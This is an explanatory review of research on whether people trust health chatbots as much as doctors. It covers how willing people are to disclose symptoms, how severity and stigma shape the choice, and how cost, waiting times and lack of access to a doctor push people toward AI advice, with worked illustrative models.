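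Aras and colleagues found the largest gap in trust between doctors and a chatbot. In their survey, 92.3% of respondents would trust a doctor's diagnosis of a serious illness, while 14.6% would trust ChatGPT's. They surveyed 568 adults between March and June 2024. The sample was not random, the median age was 31, and a third of respondents worked in healthcare or science.

The gap was almost as wide for advice to see a specialist, which 96.4% of the same respondents would trust from a doctor and 17.1% from ChatGPT. This is surprising, because following such advice from a chatbot leads to a human expert and usually takes only time and money. Some people may have been thinking of a formal referral, which ChatGPT cannot make. Others may have been giving their general opinion of ChatGPT, in which case the 14.6% is weak evidence of how they would treat a particular diagnosis.

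### Whether people open up more to machines

A common argument for health chatbots is that people will tell a machine things they would hide from a doctor. It draws on the "online disinhibition effect", which *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* attributes partly to anonymity and not being watched. In some earlier research, people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of revealing personal things and showed their emotions more strongly.

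Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a medical setting in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, an experiment with 373 people. Participants imagined a mental health consultation in which they had said they felt disconnected from friends and family. The conversation ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Some imagined a doctor asking it face to face. Others saw the same words in a text chat with either "Dr. Johnny Doe" or a chatbot called MindGuideBot.

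| Imagined consultation | Willingness to disclose | Feeling of being uninhibited | Belief that they had talked to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 4.78 | 4.76 | 3.10 |
| Doctor, by text chat | 4.23 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 | 4.44 | 5.92 |

The chatbot did not make people feel less inhibited, and they were clearly less willing to disclose information to it than to a doctor in the room (d = 0.59). The abstract makes the broader claim that participants were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor on a screen was small enough to be due to chance.

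That comparison is weak because many participants apparently took Dr. Doe for a machine. The Dr. Doe group's average score for believing this was 5.12 out of 7, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. The experiment therefore supports a preference for face-to-face conversation over text better than it supports a preference for humans over machines. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people held back because they lacked trust in the chatbot, but they did not measure trust.

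Participants who imagine a kind doctor may also say they would disclose something that they would hold back from a real one. People who hear voices may want to tell someone who can arrange treatment, so the result may not apply to a question about piles, where embarrassment could make a chatbot more attractive.

The hip patients in Berlin asked more questions when a chatbot answered. Donner and colleagues counted an average of 1.7 questions per patient with the doctor alone, 3.3 with ordinary ChatGPT and 4.3 with the customised version. Privacy cannot explain this, because a doctor typed in every question. Patients may have worried less about wasting the time of a doctor who was only reading out answers, or they may have been curious about the chatbot. The researchers also filled the groups one after another instead of assigning patients at random, so the groups may have differed from the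 start.

### A bias or a reasonable taste

The preference for a human clinician is a bias if it depends on a false belief, and some of it probably does. In *For patients to trust medical AI they need to understand it*, published by Harvard Business Review, researchers report finding that people resist medical AI partly because its decisions seem like a black box. People also wrongly believe that they understand how doctors decide, so a patient who rejects AI for being mysterious may be holding it to a standard that their doctor doesn't meet either.

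Worry about uniqueness neglect is harder to call a mistake, because two providers with the same overall accuracy can be right about different patients. Take a hypothetical group of 100 patients, of whom 90 are typical and 10 are unusual. A doctor correctly diagnoses 81 of the typical patients and 9 of the unusual ones, for a total of 90. A machine also correctly diagnoses 90, but 88 of them are typical and only 2 are unusual.

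An unusual patient is better off with the doctor, who has a 90% chance of being right compared with the machine's 20%. A typical patient is better off with the machine, which is right 98% of the time. The worry about being treated as average is therefore sensible only for unusual patients. Many people feel unusual, but most of them can't be among the 10% who are. Patients also can't easily tell which group they are in, since an odd medical history matters only for some problems.

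Other reasons for wanting a human don't depend on accuracy. A patient may value being examined by someone they know, or having someone sit with them after bad news, and neither preference is a mistake about medicine. The experiments suggest that for most people this preference isn't absolute, since better accuracy persuades many of them to accept AI. It is also reasonable to want a second doctor when AI and the first doctor disagree, because the disagreement is a sign that the diagnosis is uncertain.

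For some people, preferring a human clinician is part of a wider worldview, and better accuracy figures would probably not change their minds. Robertson and colleagues found that people who considered religion important had 36% lower odds of choosing the AI clinic, and some of the Tucson patients were confident that God would work through human doctors.

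## How serious or embarrassing the problem seems

How much people want a doctor depends on what is wrong with them. Someone who would ask a chatbot about head lice may want a doctor if they start coughing up blood. Embarrassment might make people more willing to use a chatbot, since it can't look shocked. Researchers often study embarrassment together with stigma, the social disapproval that comes with a condition such as HIV.

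### Severity and stigma before ChatGPT

Miles, West and Nadarzynski (2021), in *Health chatbots acceptability moderated by perceived stigma and severity*, compared the effects of severity and stigma among 237 British adults. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements in May and June 2019, when most chatbots followed fixed rules. About 60% had no experience of chatbots, so the researchers first showed everyone a video about them.

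To choose the conditions, the team asked 37 other people to rate 40 entries from the NHS's online health directory for severity and stigma, on scales from 1 to 5. *Acceptability of chatbot versus General Practitioner consultations for healthcare conditions* (Miles, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, defines low as an average below 2 and high as an average above 3.5. The team chose twelve conditions, three for each combination of high or low severity and high or low stigma, including severe depression with suicidal thoughts, coughing up blood, and suspected head lice.

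For each condition, participants rated how willing they would be to use a GP, a chatbot, or both "to find out what is wrong and recommend treatment". The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 (not very willing at all) to 5 (very willing).

| Type of condition | GP | GP and chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, more stigmatised | 4.20 | 3.44 | 2.85 |
| Severe, less stigmatised | 4.65 | 3.43 | 2.51 |
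| Mild, more stigmatised | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.44 |
| Mild, less stigmatised | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.52 |

For mild conditions, participants had no clear preference between a GP and a chatbot. For severe ones, they rated the GP 1.74 points higher on average, because they were more willing to see a GP and less willing to use a chatbot than they were for mild conditions.

Ratings of a GP combined with a chatbot hardly changed with the health condition. For severe problems, people preferred the combination to a chatbot alone, but liked a GP alone best. Miles found this surprising, since the combination includes everything a GP offers, and suggested that people give more weight to the part they dislike. People may also have expected the chatbot to stand between them and the GP.

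The researchers used an analysis of variance, which divides the differences in ratings among their possible causes, to test whether the gaps between the GP, the chatbot and the combination changed with severity or stigma. They measured effect size with partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. It was 0.38 for severity but only about 0.065 for stigma.

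The partial η² for stigma is 0.065. The paper prints it as 0.65, which would make stigma matter more than severity, but this is a misprint. Partial η² can be calculated from the test statistic F and its two degrees of freedom. For stigma, F is 12.99 and the degrees of freedom are 2 and 372, so partial η² is (12.99 × 2) / (12.99 × 2 + 372), or 0.065.

Stigma made a difference only for severe conditions, where it reduced the GP's lead over the chatbot from 2.14 points to 1.35. More than half of that change came from people being less willing to see a GP, rather than more willing to use a chatbot. Even for conditions that were both severe and stigmatised, the chatbot's average rating was below the midpoint of 3.

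Participants were more willing to use a GP than a chatbot for stigmatised conditions (3.85 against 3.14), but the University of Westminster's press release was headlined "Patients more likely to discuss highly stigmatising health conditions with AI chatbot than healthcare professionals".

The study used only three conditions of each type, so the effect of stigma might also be due to something else about those conditions. For instance, a person with suicidal thoughts might prefer a crisis line or a psychiatrist to a GP, which would lower the GP's rating even if the person felt no shame. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis covered only about 193 of the 237 participants, presumably because the others skipped a question.

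The team's choice of conditions probably made the effect of severity look larger than it would be for everyday complaints. They left out conditions with an average severity rating between 2 and 3.5, so participants compared clearly mild problems with clearly severe ones. Many real decisions are about problems in between, such as a headache that has lasted a week.

### Embarrassment since 2019

In a British experiment published in 2023, 402 adults imagined having two conditions and chose either a doctor or a chatbot for a first consultation about each. One condition was potentially embarrassing, such as psoriasis or pain during sex, and the other potentially stigmatised, such as diabetes or HIV. About 66% chose the doctor both times, 12% chose the chatbot both times, and 22% chose one of each. Most people preferred the doctor for each of the eight conditions tested.

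The chatbot was more popular for low libido and pain during sex than for psoriasis and irritable bowel syndrome. This difference had an effect size (φ) of about 0.26, compared with about 0.15 for the link between self-management confidence and interest in the asthma chatbot. Among the stigmatised conditions, whether the symptoms were sexual made no clear difference to the chatbot's popularity. People may have been less willing to rely on a chatbot for HIV or another infection because these conditions would need treatment.

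Participants expected talking to a doctor to be more embarrassing and stressful than using a chatbot, but also more confidential. The chatbot apparently appealed to them because they wouldn't have to describe the problem to someone in person, not because they thought it would be more private. Those who preferred the chatbot also thought they would seek advice earlier with it. If so, some of them would be using it when they would otherwise have kept the problem to themselves, rather than as a substitute for seeing a doctor.

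Embarrassment is a secondary motive among people who already use chatbots. King's College London asked British users for their top three reasons for asking a chatbot about health. Convenience was the most common, chosen by 46%. A quarter chose being able to discuss their concerns anonymously, 14% chose discomfort with telling friends or family, and 10% chose discomfort with telling a professional.

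Two recent experiments found that stigma or sensitivity made little or no difference. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, Guo and Chen (2025) asked 249 people to evaluate consultations about AIDS or heart disease. Both illnesses are serious, but AIDS carries far more stigma. People trusted a doctor's diagnosis more than one from AI, whether or not a doctor was also involved. Stigma did not noticeably change this, though an experiment this size could have missed a small effect.

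*LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger sample of 1,388 adults from a Dutch panel that recruits at random from the population register. In September 2025, each participant read two scenarios about either physical or psychological conditions, one more sensitive than the other. The conditions included anaemia and an eating disorder. Participants' average intention to use a chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.83 for the less sensitive conditions and 2.75 for the more sensitive ones.

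That difference is about 0.07 standard deviations, and it goes against the idea that people turn to chatbots for sensitive subjects. Sensitivity also had no clear effect on people's willingness to share personal information with the chatbot. Experience with chatbots mattered considerably more. People who had heard of chatbots but never used one scored about 0.33 standard deviations lower on intention than people who had used one, after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics and for views of the benefits and risks.

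The scenarios may explain why sensitivity mattered so little. Participants imagined that they had already seen a doctor or psychologist and were asking the chatbot follow-up questions or having it summarise a letter, so the most embarrassing conversation was over. Guo and Chen likewise asked people to evaluate a consultation, not to decide whether to have one. Embarrassment may matter most before someone has told anyone about the problem, as in the 2023 experiment.

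Imagined embarrassment may also be a poor predictor of what people do. In the experiment by Alsaad and colleagues, people who imagined a mental health consultation were less willing to disclose symptoms to a chatbot than to a doctor in person. But *Disclosure is not destigmatization* cites research in which American service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual human interviewer than in their standard assessment after deployment. They were describing their own symptoms, and some may have worried that an official assessment would harm their careers.

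*Disclosure is not destigmatization* also points out that people who open up to AI may keep hiding their distress from everyone else. A chatbot could help someone rehearse what to tell a doctor, or it could make staying silent easier to bear. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show which is more common.

### Serious illnesses and small questions

People have good reason to be more careful about advice on serious problems, because a mistake could do more harm. A one-in-ten chance of error may be acceptable for head lice, but not for chest pain. Miles and colleagues varied how much harm a mistake could do, whereas a German experiment varied how often mistakes happened.

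*Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* surveyed 3,030 adults in Germany from December 2023 to February 2024. Each person read two descriptions of a hospital using AI to relieve its doctors, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. The researchers randomly varied how independent, costly, reliable and transparent the AI was. People then rated their opposition from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (completely opposed). The table shows how each feature changed their opposition to AI in diagnosis.

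| Feature of the AI | Compared with | Change in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Makes wrong decisions more often than doctors | As often as doctors | +0.78 |
| Makes wrong decisions less often than doctors | As often as doctors | −0.70 |
| Doctors cannot trace its decisions and nobody monitors it | Traceable and constantly monitored | +0.86 |
| Partly traceable and sometimes monitored | Traceable and constantly monitored | +0.18 |
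| Decides alone and tells the patient | Works with doctors, who decide | +0.41 |
| Costs double over ten years | Costs stay the same | +0.47 |
| Costs halve over ten years | Costs stay the same | +0.07 |

Reliability mattered most. Support for AI in diagnosis differed by 1.48 points between the least and most reliable AI, and reliability explained 10.5% of the variation in support. Transparency explained no more than 4% of the variation in any rating, and cost and independence explained 1.5% or less. The effect of halving costs was small enough to be due to chance. Results for treatment were very similar.

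The experiment did not vary how ill the patient was, so it can't directly show how severity affects attitudes to AI. Respondents who considered their own health worse than average objected less to AI that made decisions alone or cost more. This seems to conflict with the survey by Busch and colleagues, in which hospital patients in very poor health were much more negative about AI. But "worse than average" covered a fifth of the German sample, including many people with fairly minor problems. The German researchers also compared many subgroups, some of which would differ by chance.

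People with a serious illness consider some questions about it minor. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, Khairat, Mehraby and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 women who had had breast cancer and 4 men who had had prostate cancer between September and December 2024. They counted anyone with a diagnosis as a survivor, whether or not treatment had ended. All 21 participants preferred a clinician to a chatbot for advice about their cancer, but they generally saw no need to consult a clinician about something minor, such as a slight side effect of a procedure.

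One woman said she might not check a chatbot's answer to a general question with her doctor, but if the answer was to eat more ginger, she might ask whether that would interact with her medicines. Advice that is trivial for most people could matter to her because of her treatment, and the chatbot wouldn't have her medical history. How risky a question is therefore depends on both the question and the illness.

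Other participants wanted a clinician to narrow down the possibilities. One man with prostate cancer had spent a lot of time and money looking into treatment options before a surgeon told him in a short conversation which one to choose. The interviews describe such reasons well but can't show how common they are. Nearly all the participants were white and had a degree, and the researchers recruited them through cancer survivor organisations, so they may have had better support than most patients.

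Severity can also make people more interested in a chatbot. In the survey by Moradbakhti, people who considered their asthma somewhat or very serious were more interested in a chatbot, AsthmaBot, than those who did not. This does not contradict the results of Miles and colleagues, because the two surveys asked about different kinds of help. Miles and colleagues asked about diagnosis and treatment, whereas people with asthma usually know what is wrong and have a doctor. AsthmaBot would have helped them with an illness they deal with every day.

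A frightening new symptom raises one urgent question that could be dangerous to get wrong, while a serious long-term illness raises many smaller questions between appointments, such as whether to exercise on a cold day or what a word in a hospital letter means. The same person might take sudden breathlessness straight to a doctor and ask a chatbot about everyday wheezing. None of these studies tested this explanation, which would require varying the severity of the illness separately from what people want to know.

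### Judging severity before knowing what is wrong

People may want a doctor for serious problems and accept a chatbot for minor ones, but they often don't know how serious their problem is. This uncertainty is a common reason for asking a chatbot. In the King's College London survey, 39% of users said one of their top three reasons was being unsure whether a concern was serious enough for a GP.

Most experiments on severity tell participants what condition they have, such as an eating disorder. Outside an experiment, someone with a stomach ache has to decide whether it is indigestion or appendicitis, and a chatbot's answer may change how serious it seems. Perceived severity can therefore be a result of asking a chatbot as well as a reason for asking or not asking one.

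King's College London asked British adults when they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional reviewing them, and 27% chose minor or non-urgent conditions only. A rule like that requires someone to decide first whether a condition is minor, and if the AI decides, it has already made the most important decision without review.

Users may not see deciding whether a symptom needs treatment as a medical decision. *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* reports that, in written comments, 19 people said a chatbot's guidance helped them judge how urgent their condition was and whether to seek treatment, and 23 said chatbots should never replace a professional diagnosis. But guidance that persuades someone a symptom doesn't need a doctor is in effect a diagnosis that nothing serious is wrong.

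Asking a chatbot how serious a symptom is can still make sense, depending on what the person would do otherwise. In an invented example, 100 people have a symptom they can't judge, and 10 of them need a doctor. A chatbot tells 8 of those 10 to see one, along with 18 of the 90 who don't need to. It reassures the other 74, including 2 who need a doctor.

| What all 100 would have done without the chatbot | What changes if they follow its advice |
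|---|---|
| Seen a doctor | 72 avoid an unnecessary visit, and 2 who need a doctor stay at home |
| Waited at home | 8 who need a doctor see one, and 18 make an unnecessary visit |

The chatbot is equally accurate in both rows, but it leaves some ill people worse off only in the first. For someone it reassures, the chance of needing a doctor falls from 10% to about 3% (2/74). That may be low enough to skip the doctor if the worst possibility is an infected insect bite, but not if it is a heart attack. People therefore still need some idea of how serious the problem could be, even when the chatbot's answer is fairly accurate.

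People can avoid having to judge how serious some symptoms are by learning in advance which ones always need a doctor. Someone who knows that coughing up blood does, for example, doesn't need to ask a chatbot about it. This works for a short list of warning signs, but not for vague symptoms such as tiredness, which are hard to judge and usually harmless.

In the King's College London survey, 76% of users said that a chatbot had at some time encouraged them to seek professional care, while 21% said they had decided against it because of something a chatbot told them. Some people presumably had both experiences. The 76% is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot that recommends a doctor for almost everything does little to help people tell urgent problems from trivial ones. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did not make people better at choosing the right course of action.

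### What people ask in practice

Surveys about hypothetical illnesses suggest that people would use chatbots only for minor problems. Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery (2025) asked about actual use in *Use of ChatGPT to obtain health information in Australia, 2024*. Of 2,034 adults in a nationally representative survey in June 2024, about 10% had used ChatGPT for health information in the previous six months. Of these 187 users, 61% had asked at least one higher-risk question, defined as a question about taking action that would normally call for a clinician's advice.

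| What people had asked ChatGPT to do | Researchers' classification | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what symptoms mean | Higher risk | 37% |
| Say what to do about a specific health issue | Higher risk | 36% |
| Say whether someone should see a doctor | Higher risk | 12% |
| Interpret blood tests or scans | Higher risk | 9% |
| Explain a specific condition | Lower risk | 48% |
| Explain medical terms | Lower risk | 35% |
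| Give information about a medicine, test or treatment | Lower risk | 30% |
| Give information about healthy lifestyles | Lower risk | 28% |
| Help make a plan to improve someone's health | Lower risk | 24% |

Only 12% asked directly whether someone should see a doctor, but many of the 37% who asked about symptoms probably wanted to know the same thing. People who list their symptoms often get advice about seeing a doctor without asking for it.

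The researchers classified questions by type, not by condition, so the 61% doesn't show how many users asked about serious illnesses. Asking what to do about a blister, for example, counted as higher risk. Asking about a medicine's side effects or interactions counted as lower risk, although a wrong answer could be dangerous for someone who takes several drugs. The survey also didn't record whether people followed the answers, and those who asked about a worrying symptom may have seen a doctor the same day.

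Of the 1,523 people who had heard of ChatGPT but had not used it for health, 39% would consider doing so in the next six months, and 25% would consider asking it a higher-risk question. The odds of considering a higher-risk question were 2.7 times as high for people aged 65 and over as for those aged 18 to 24. Young people who were open to asking may already have done so, leaving the more reluctant ones among the non-users.

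Of the 591 non-users who would consider using ChatGPT for health, 375 (63%) would consider asking a higher-risk question, the kind that would normally go to a clinician. That is almost the same as the 61% of users who had asked one. These answers do not suggest that people save chatbots for safe questions. Most of the caution was about whether to use a chatbot for health at all.

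## Cost, waiting times and the lack of a doctor

In most experiments on this subject, participants choose between a chatbot and a doctor who is free of charge and available immediately. Outside experiments, people may be unable to afford a doctor, may have to wait three weeks for an appointment, or may have no doctor at all. Their alternative to the chatbot is then to wait or do nothing, so they may use it even if they think little of its advice.

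### People who ask because they can't see a doctor

In its first 2026 poll, KFF asked people who had used AI for health in the past year why they had done so. Being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18%. Another 27% and 26%, respectively, called these minor reasons, according to the trade news site TechTarget. Each was therefore at least a minor reason for nearly half of these users.

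| Major reason for using AI for health | All users | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50 and over | Income under $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% | 29% | 12% | 32% |
| No regular provider or no appointment | 18% | 38% | 6% | 25% |

Young and low-income users overlap, since younger adults tend to earn less and more of them lack insurance. Only 458 people answered these questions, so the figures for each group are rough, but the gap between 38% and 6% is too large to be chance. Some people who have a doctor also face delays. For 28% of users, a major reason for using AI was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider.

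People who have trouble getting care turn to other free sources too. When KFF later asked people who use social media for health, 17% said a major reason was that they lacked a regular provider or couldn't afford one. Among adults without insurance, a third said this.

In questions that West Health reports in full, Gallup distinguished recent users who could not pay for a visit (14%) from those who did not want to (27%). Respondents could give both reasons, but presumably many of the 27% could have seen a doctor and decided that their question wasn't worth the fee. Of the same users, 16% could not reach a provider, 21% had no time to make an appointment, and 42% wanted help outside office hours. About a fifth (21%) had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider, which could make even a free, immediate visit seem less worthwhile.

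Raynes and Maese found that 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

In Britain, where seeing an NHS doctor is free, waiting matters more than price. King's College London found that 25% of people who had used a chatbot for health listed waiting too long for NHS services among their top three reasons for doing so, while 11% listed the cost of private care. People could choose only three reasons, so some who had waited too long may have chosen others, such as convenience or curiosity, instead.

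### Who uses chatbots and why

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income Americans use chatbots for health, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income Americans. If cost drives people to chatbots, poorer people might be expected to use them most.

These findings are compatible because Pew measured who uses chatbots for health and Gallup measured why. If Gallup's percentages for the poorest and richest households also apply to Pew's lower-income and upper-income users, then of every 100 lower-income adults, 28 use a chatbot for health, about 9 of them because they could not pay for a doctor (28 × 0.32). Of every 100 upper-income adults, 48 use one, but only about 1 for that reason (48 × 0.02). The remaining 19 lower-income and 47 upper-income users had only other reasons. These numbers are approximate because the two polls define use and income differently, but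 the pattern would hold even with fairly large errors.

Income probably affects those other reasons through familiarity with the technology. Kikuchi and colleagues note that the groups most likely to use chatbots for health are mostly the same groups that are most likely to use them for anything. Someone who uses ChatGPT all day at work can easily ask it about a sore knee, but a person who has never opened it has to learn how first, perhaps while ill.

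The wording of a question about cost also matters. In Pew's survey, 22% of all adults, or about two-thirds of those who use chatbots for health (22/34), said that getting health information at little or no cost was a reason. That is far more than KFF's 19% of users, because people can like a free service even if they can afford a doctor.

Insurance measures access to care more directly than income does. Rich and poor people differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether poor access makes people use chatbots more. *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, a summary of KFF's poll by the policy group Texas 2036, reports that 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for health, compared with 31% of insured adults. KFF found no difference between the two groups in use for physical health, so the gap comes from mental health, for which 30% of uninsured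 and 14% of insured adults had used AI.

Age probably explains part of that gap, since uninsured adults tend to be younger and young adults use AI for mental health far more than older ones. A poll of 1,343 people also includes perhaps a hundred uninsured adults, so their figures are imprecise. Still, a gap only in the use of AI for mental health would make sense if therapy is harder to get than an appointment for a physical complaint.

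### Whether poor access increases trust

People can use a chatbot without thinking it is as good as a doctor. In KFF's first poll, only 18% of users said a major reason was that they felt AI's information was as reliable as a provider's, while 65% cited wanting a quick answer as a major reason. Reliability was at least a minor reason for 65% and not a reason for about a third. Some of that third may still trust AI but have had other reasons for asking.

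NORC found slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care, which is some evidence that they don't use chatbots purely out of necessity. They may trust it more because they are younger or have had more practice with chatbots. They may also have fewer chances to find out that an answer was wrong, because no doctor corrects it. Some people may think better of a source once they depend on it.

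However, unhappiness with the health service does not necessarily make AI more welcome. In the British survey, 62% of people dissatisfied with the way the NHS is run would be uncomfortable if a clinician used an AI chatbot in their consultation, compared with 48% of those who were satisfied. These figures exclude people who had already been in such a consultation. But people can be dissatisfied with the NHS without having trouble getting an appointment, and some may see a GP's use of a chatbot as another sign of the service's decline.

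NORC describes a small difference in trust, so trust alone probably can't explain why people without a doctor turn to AI. They also have worse alternatives.

### A model of the choice

A small model with invented numbers shows how a person's choice can change while their trust stays the same. Suppose someone scores each option in points, with doing nothing scoring 0. The value of following a source's advice is

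trust × benefit of good advice − (1 − trust) × harm of bad advice − price − cost of delay

Here, trust means how likely the person thinks the advice is to be good. They put this at 95% for a doctor and only 60% for a chatbot, but the chatbot is free and immediate.

The problem is either an itchy rash or a new breast lump. For the rash, good advice adds 20 points, bad advice subtracts 20, and each day of delay subtracts 1. For the lump, good advice adds 100 points and each day of delay subtracts 5. Bad advice about the lump subtracts 400, because it could mean ignoring a cancer. With easy access, seeing the doctor subtracts 2 points and takes one day. With poor access, it subtracts 8 points and takes ten days.

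For the rash, the chatbot is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20, or 4 points. The doctor is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20, or 18 points, which falls to 15 with easy access and 0 with poor access after subtracting price and delay. The values for the lump come from the same formula.

| Problem and access | Value of doctor | Value of chatbot | Choice | Trust needed to choose the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
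| Rash, easy access | 15 | 4 | Doctor | 88% |
| Rash, poor access | 0 | 4 | Chatbot | 50% |
| Lump, easy access | 68 | −100 | Doctor | 94% |
| Lump, poor access | 17 | −100 | Doctor | 83% |

When access to a doctor gets worse, the person with the rash switches to the chatbot, although they still expect four in ten of its answers to be bad. The last column shows the minimum trust in the chatbot that would make it a better choice than the doctor. Poor access lowers this minimum from 88% to 50% for the rash, but only from 94% to 83% for the lump, so the person with the lump waits ten days for the doctor.

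If the doctor's price rose from 8 points to 30, the visit for the lump would be worth −5 and following the chatbot would still be worth −100, so the person would do neither. A distrustful person with a severe symptom may therefore avoid relying on a chatbot and still not see a doctor, because they can't afford the appointment.

The model describes relying on a chatbot's advice better than it describes asking for it, since asking commits people to little. Someone can ask about the lump, planning to see a doctor if the chatbot recommends it and to ignore any reassurance. But few people follow such a plan perfectly, and reassurance is hard to ignore when a visit is expensive.

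### Experiments on waiting, accuracy and price

Two conference posters from the University of South Florida describe experiments close to this model, but with diagnostic devices rather than chatbots. In the first experiment reported by Brooks (2020), 408 people imagined going to a doctor about either a suspicious mole or a rash. The wait was 30 minutes, one hour, or two hours or more, and the doctor was right 80% or 90% of the time. Participants gave the lowest accuracy at which they would use an AI device to avoid the wait.

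Participants accepted a less accurate device when the wait for a doctor was longer, the doctor was less accurate or the condition was less serious. The doctor's accuracy had by far the largest effect (partial η² = 0.51), followed by the wait (0.15) and severity (0.02). When the wait was long and the doctor was right 90% of the time, participants would accept a device less accurate than the doctor.

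In the second experiment, 196 people chose between a doctor who was right 90% of the time and a device that was right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. About 65% would accept the less accurate device when the wait was very long and the condition was mild. Waiting time and the device's accuracy had similar effects (0.12 and 0.11), and severity had a smaller one (0.05). The result for severity is less certain because the condition is always a mole in one part of the poster but varies in severity in another.

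Pezzo (2021), a co-author of the earlier critique of research on resistance to medical AI, gave 172 people the same choice for checking a suspicious mole. Many again preferred a slightly inferior device to waiting two hours or more. People who worried more about uniqueness neglect chose the device less often, but their choices also depended more on its accuracy.

According to the poster, even a malignant mole leaves time to see a doctor later, so a second experiment used a possible heart problem. The 139 participants imagined that they had a history of panic attacks and were having serious chest pains on the way to the airport. Going to hospital would mean missing a nine-hour flight and perhaps losing a business deal. An Apple Watch indicated that they were fine, and they rated how likely they were to board.

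Participants were more willing to board when the watch was more accurate (η² = 0.34) and when the wait for another trip was longer (η² = 0.13). People will apparently take some risk for convenience even when the problem might be fatal. But participants could attribute the pain to panic attacks, and because the choice was hypothetical, they faced no real risk of a heart attack over the ocean.

In all but one of the experiments, the researchers told participants how accurate the device was, and the figure was never below 85%. In the other, participants set the minimum accuracy themselves. Someone using a chatbot at home has no such figure and may suspect that the chatbot is much less accurate. The experiments show that people trade accuracy for time, but they provide little evidence about people who distrust the technology.

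The best evidence on price comes from a study in Germany, *Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population* (Jagemann, Stegemann and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,108 adults chose among mental health treatments in August and September 2023. Each person saw 20 sets of three treatments, which differed in provider (a psychotherapist or AI), content, price and how soon feedback came. They could also reject all three. The researchers estimated how many points each feature added to or subtracted from a treatment's appeal.

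With everything else equal, only about 8% preferred AI to a therapist. But price affected a treatment's appeal more than the provider did, accounting for 55% of the differences compared with 31%. The totals below add the published scores for provider and price. A higher total means a more attractive treatment.

| Treatment | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist, fully covered by insurance | 160 | 158 |
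| Therapist, €35 a month | 68 | 59 |
| AI, fully covered by insurance | 39 | 50 |
| Therapist, €120 a month | −46 | −55 |

On average, people would pay €35 a month for a therapist rather than use AI for free, but they would not pay €120. If a therapist's appeal falls steadily between those two prices, women would switch to free AI at about €57 a month and men at about €42. Individuals vary widely around these averages, and Germans are used to insurance paying for therapy, so they may object to fees more than people elsewhere. Even so, the result fits the model well, because people who clearly prefer a human may still choose AI when the human costs too much.

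Waiting accounted for only 4% of the differences in appeal, but Jagemann and colleagues only compared feedback within an hour with feedback within three days. They cite an average wait of 142 days between a first consultation and the start of therapy, and Germans might mind a wait that long more than one of three days.

People may not mind short waits. In *Patients' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Applications Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, a choice experiment in China, most people preferred a 20-minute wait and a 15-minute diagnosis to no wait and an immediate diagnosis. The researchers suggest that a longer diagnosis seems more credible. If they are right, a chatbot's instant reply could put some people off.

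*Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Clinicians Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes another Chinese experiment, in which participants in 2017 were willing to pay ¥1.60 for each extra percentage point of accuracy. At that rate, a service that is 10 points less accurate would have to be about ¥16 cheaper to be equally attractive.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 choice studies on medical AI published in English by March 2026, and lists only two as being about chatbots. In those two, cost mattered most to 500 people choosing a mental health chatbot in South Korea, and effectiveness mattered most to 957 people choosing a general health chatbot in China. Across all the studies, effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 situations. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a feature can seem unimportant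 because researchers varied it too little, as they did with waiting time in the German experiment.

### Users who don't see a doctor afterwards

Many people who ask AI about their health don't go on to see a professional. The main figures come from three surveys that measured different things.

| What people reported | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No follow-up with a provider about physical health (KFF) | US adults who had asked AI about it in the past year | 42% |
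| No follow-up with a professional about mental health (KFF) | US adults who had asked AI about it in the past year | 58% |
| Skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of AI's advice (Raynes and Maese) | US adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | 14% |
| Ever decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said (King's College London) | UK adults who had used a chatbot for health | 21% |

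KFF's figures are the highest because they include people who never meant to see a doctor. The 42%, for example, could include someone who asked how much protein is in an egg and had no reason to call a doctor afterwards. Gallup and King's College London counted only people who said AI had changed their minds. Their figures are closer to measuring an effect of chatbots, but they rely on people knowing what they would otherwise have done.

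Young adults are the least likely to see a provider after asking AI about their physical health. Of all Americans aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked and 21% had asked but not followed up. So about 58% of the young people who asked did not follow up (21/36), compared with 42% of users of all ages. Trouble getting care may be one reason, since young users were also the most likely to lack a regular doctor or an appointment. But young people also tend to have less serious problems, and Texas 2036 points out that KFF did not ask why people hadn't followed up.

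None of these figures shows harm by itself. A skipped visit harms someone only if they needed care, would have got it without the chatbot, and ended up worse off for going without. Gallup's 14% would count a person who cancelled an appointment and cleared up their hay fever with pharmacy tablets the same as one who cancelled because a chatbot called a melanoma a harmless mole. King's College London similarly notes that some of the conditions behind its 21% will have been too minor to need a professional, and that there is no way to know which.

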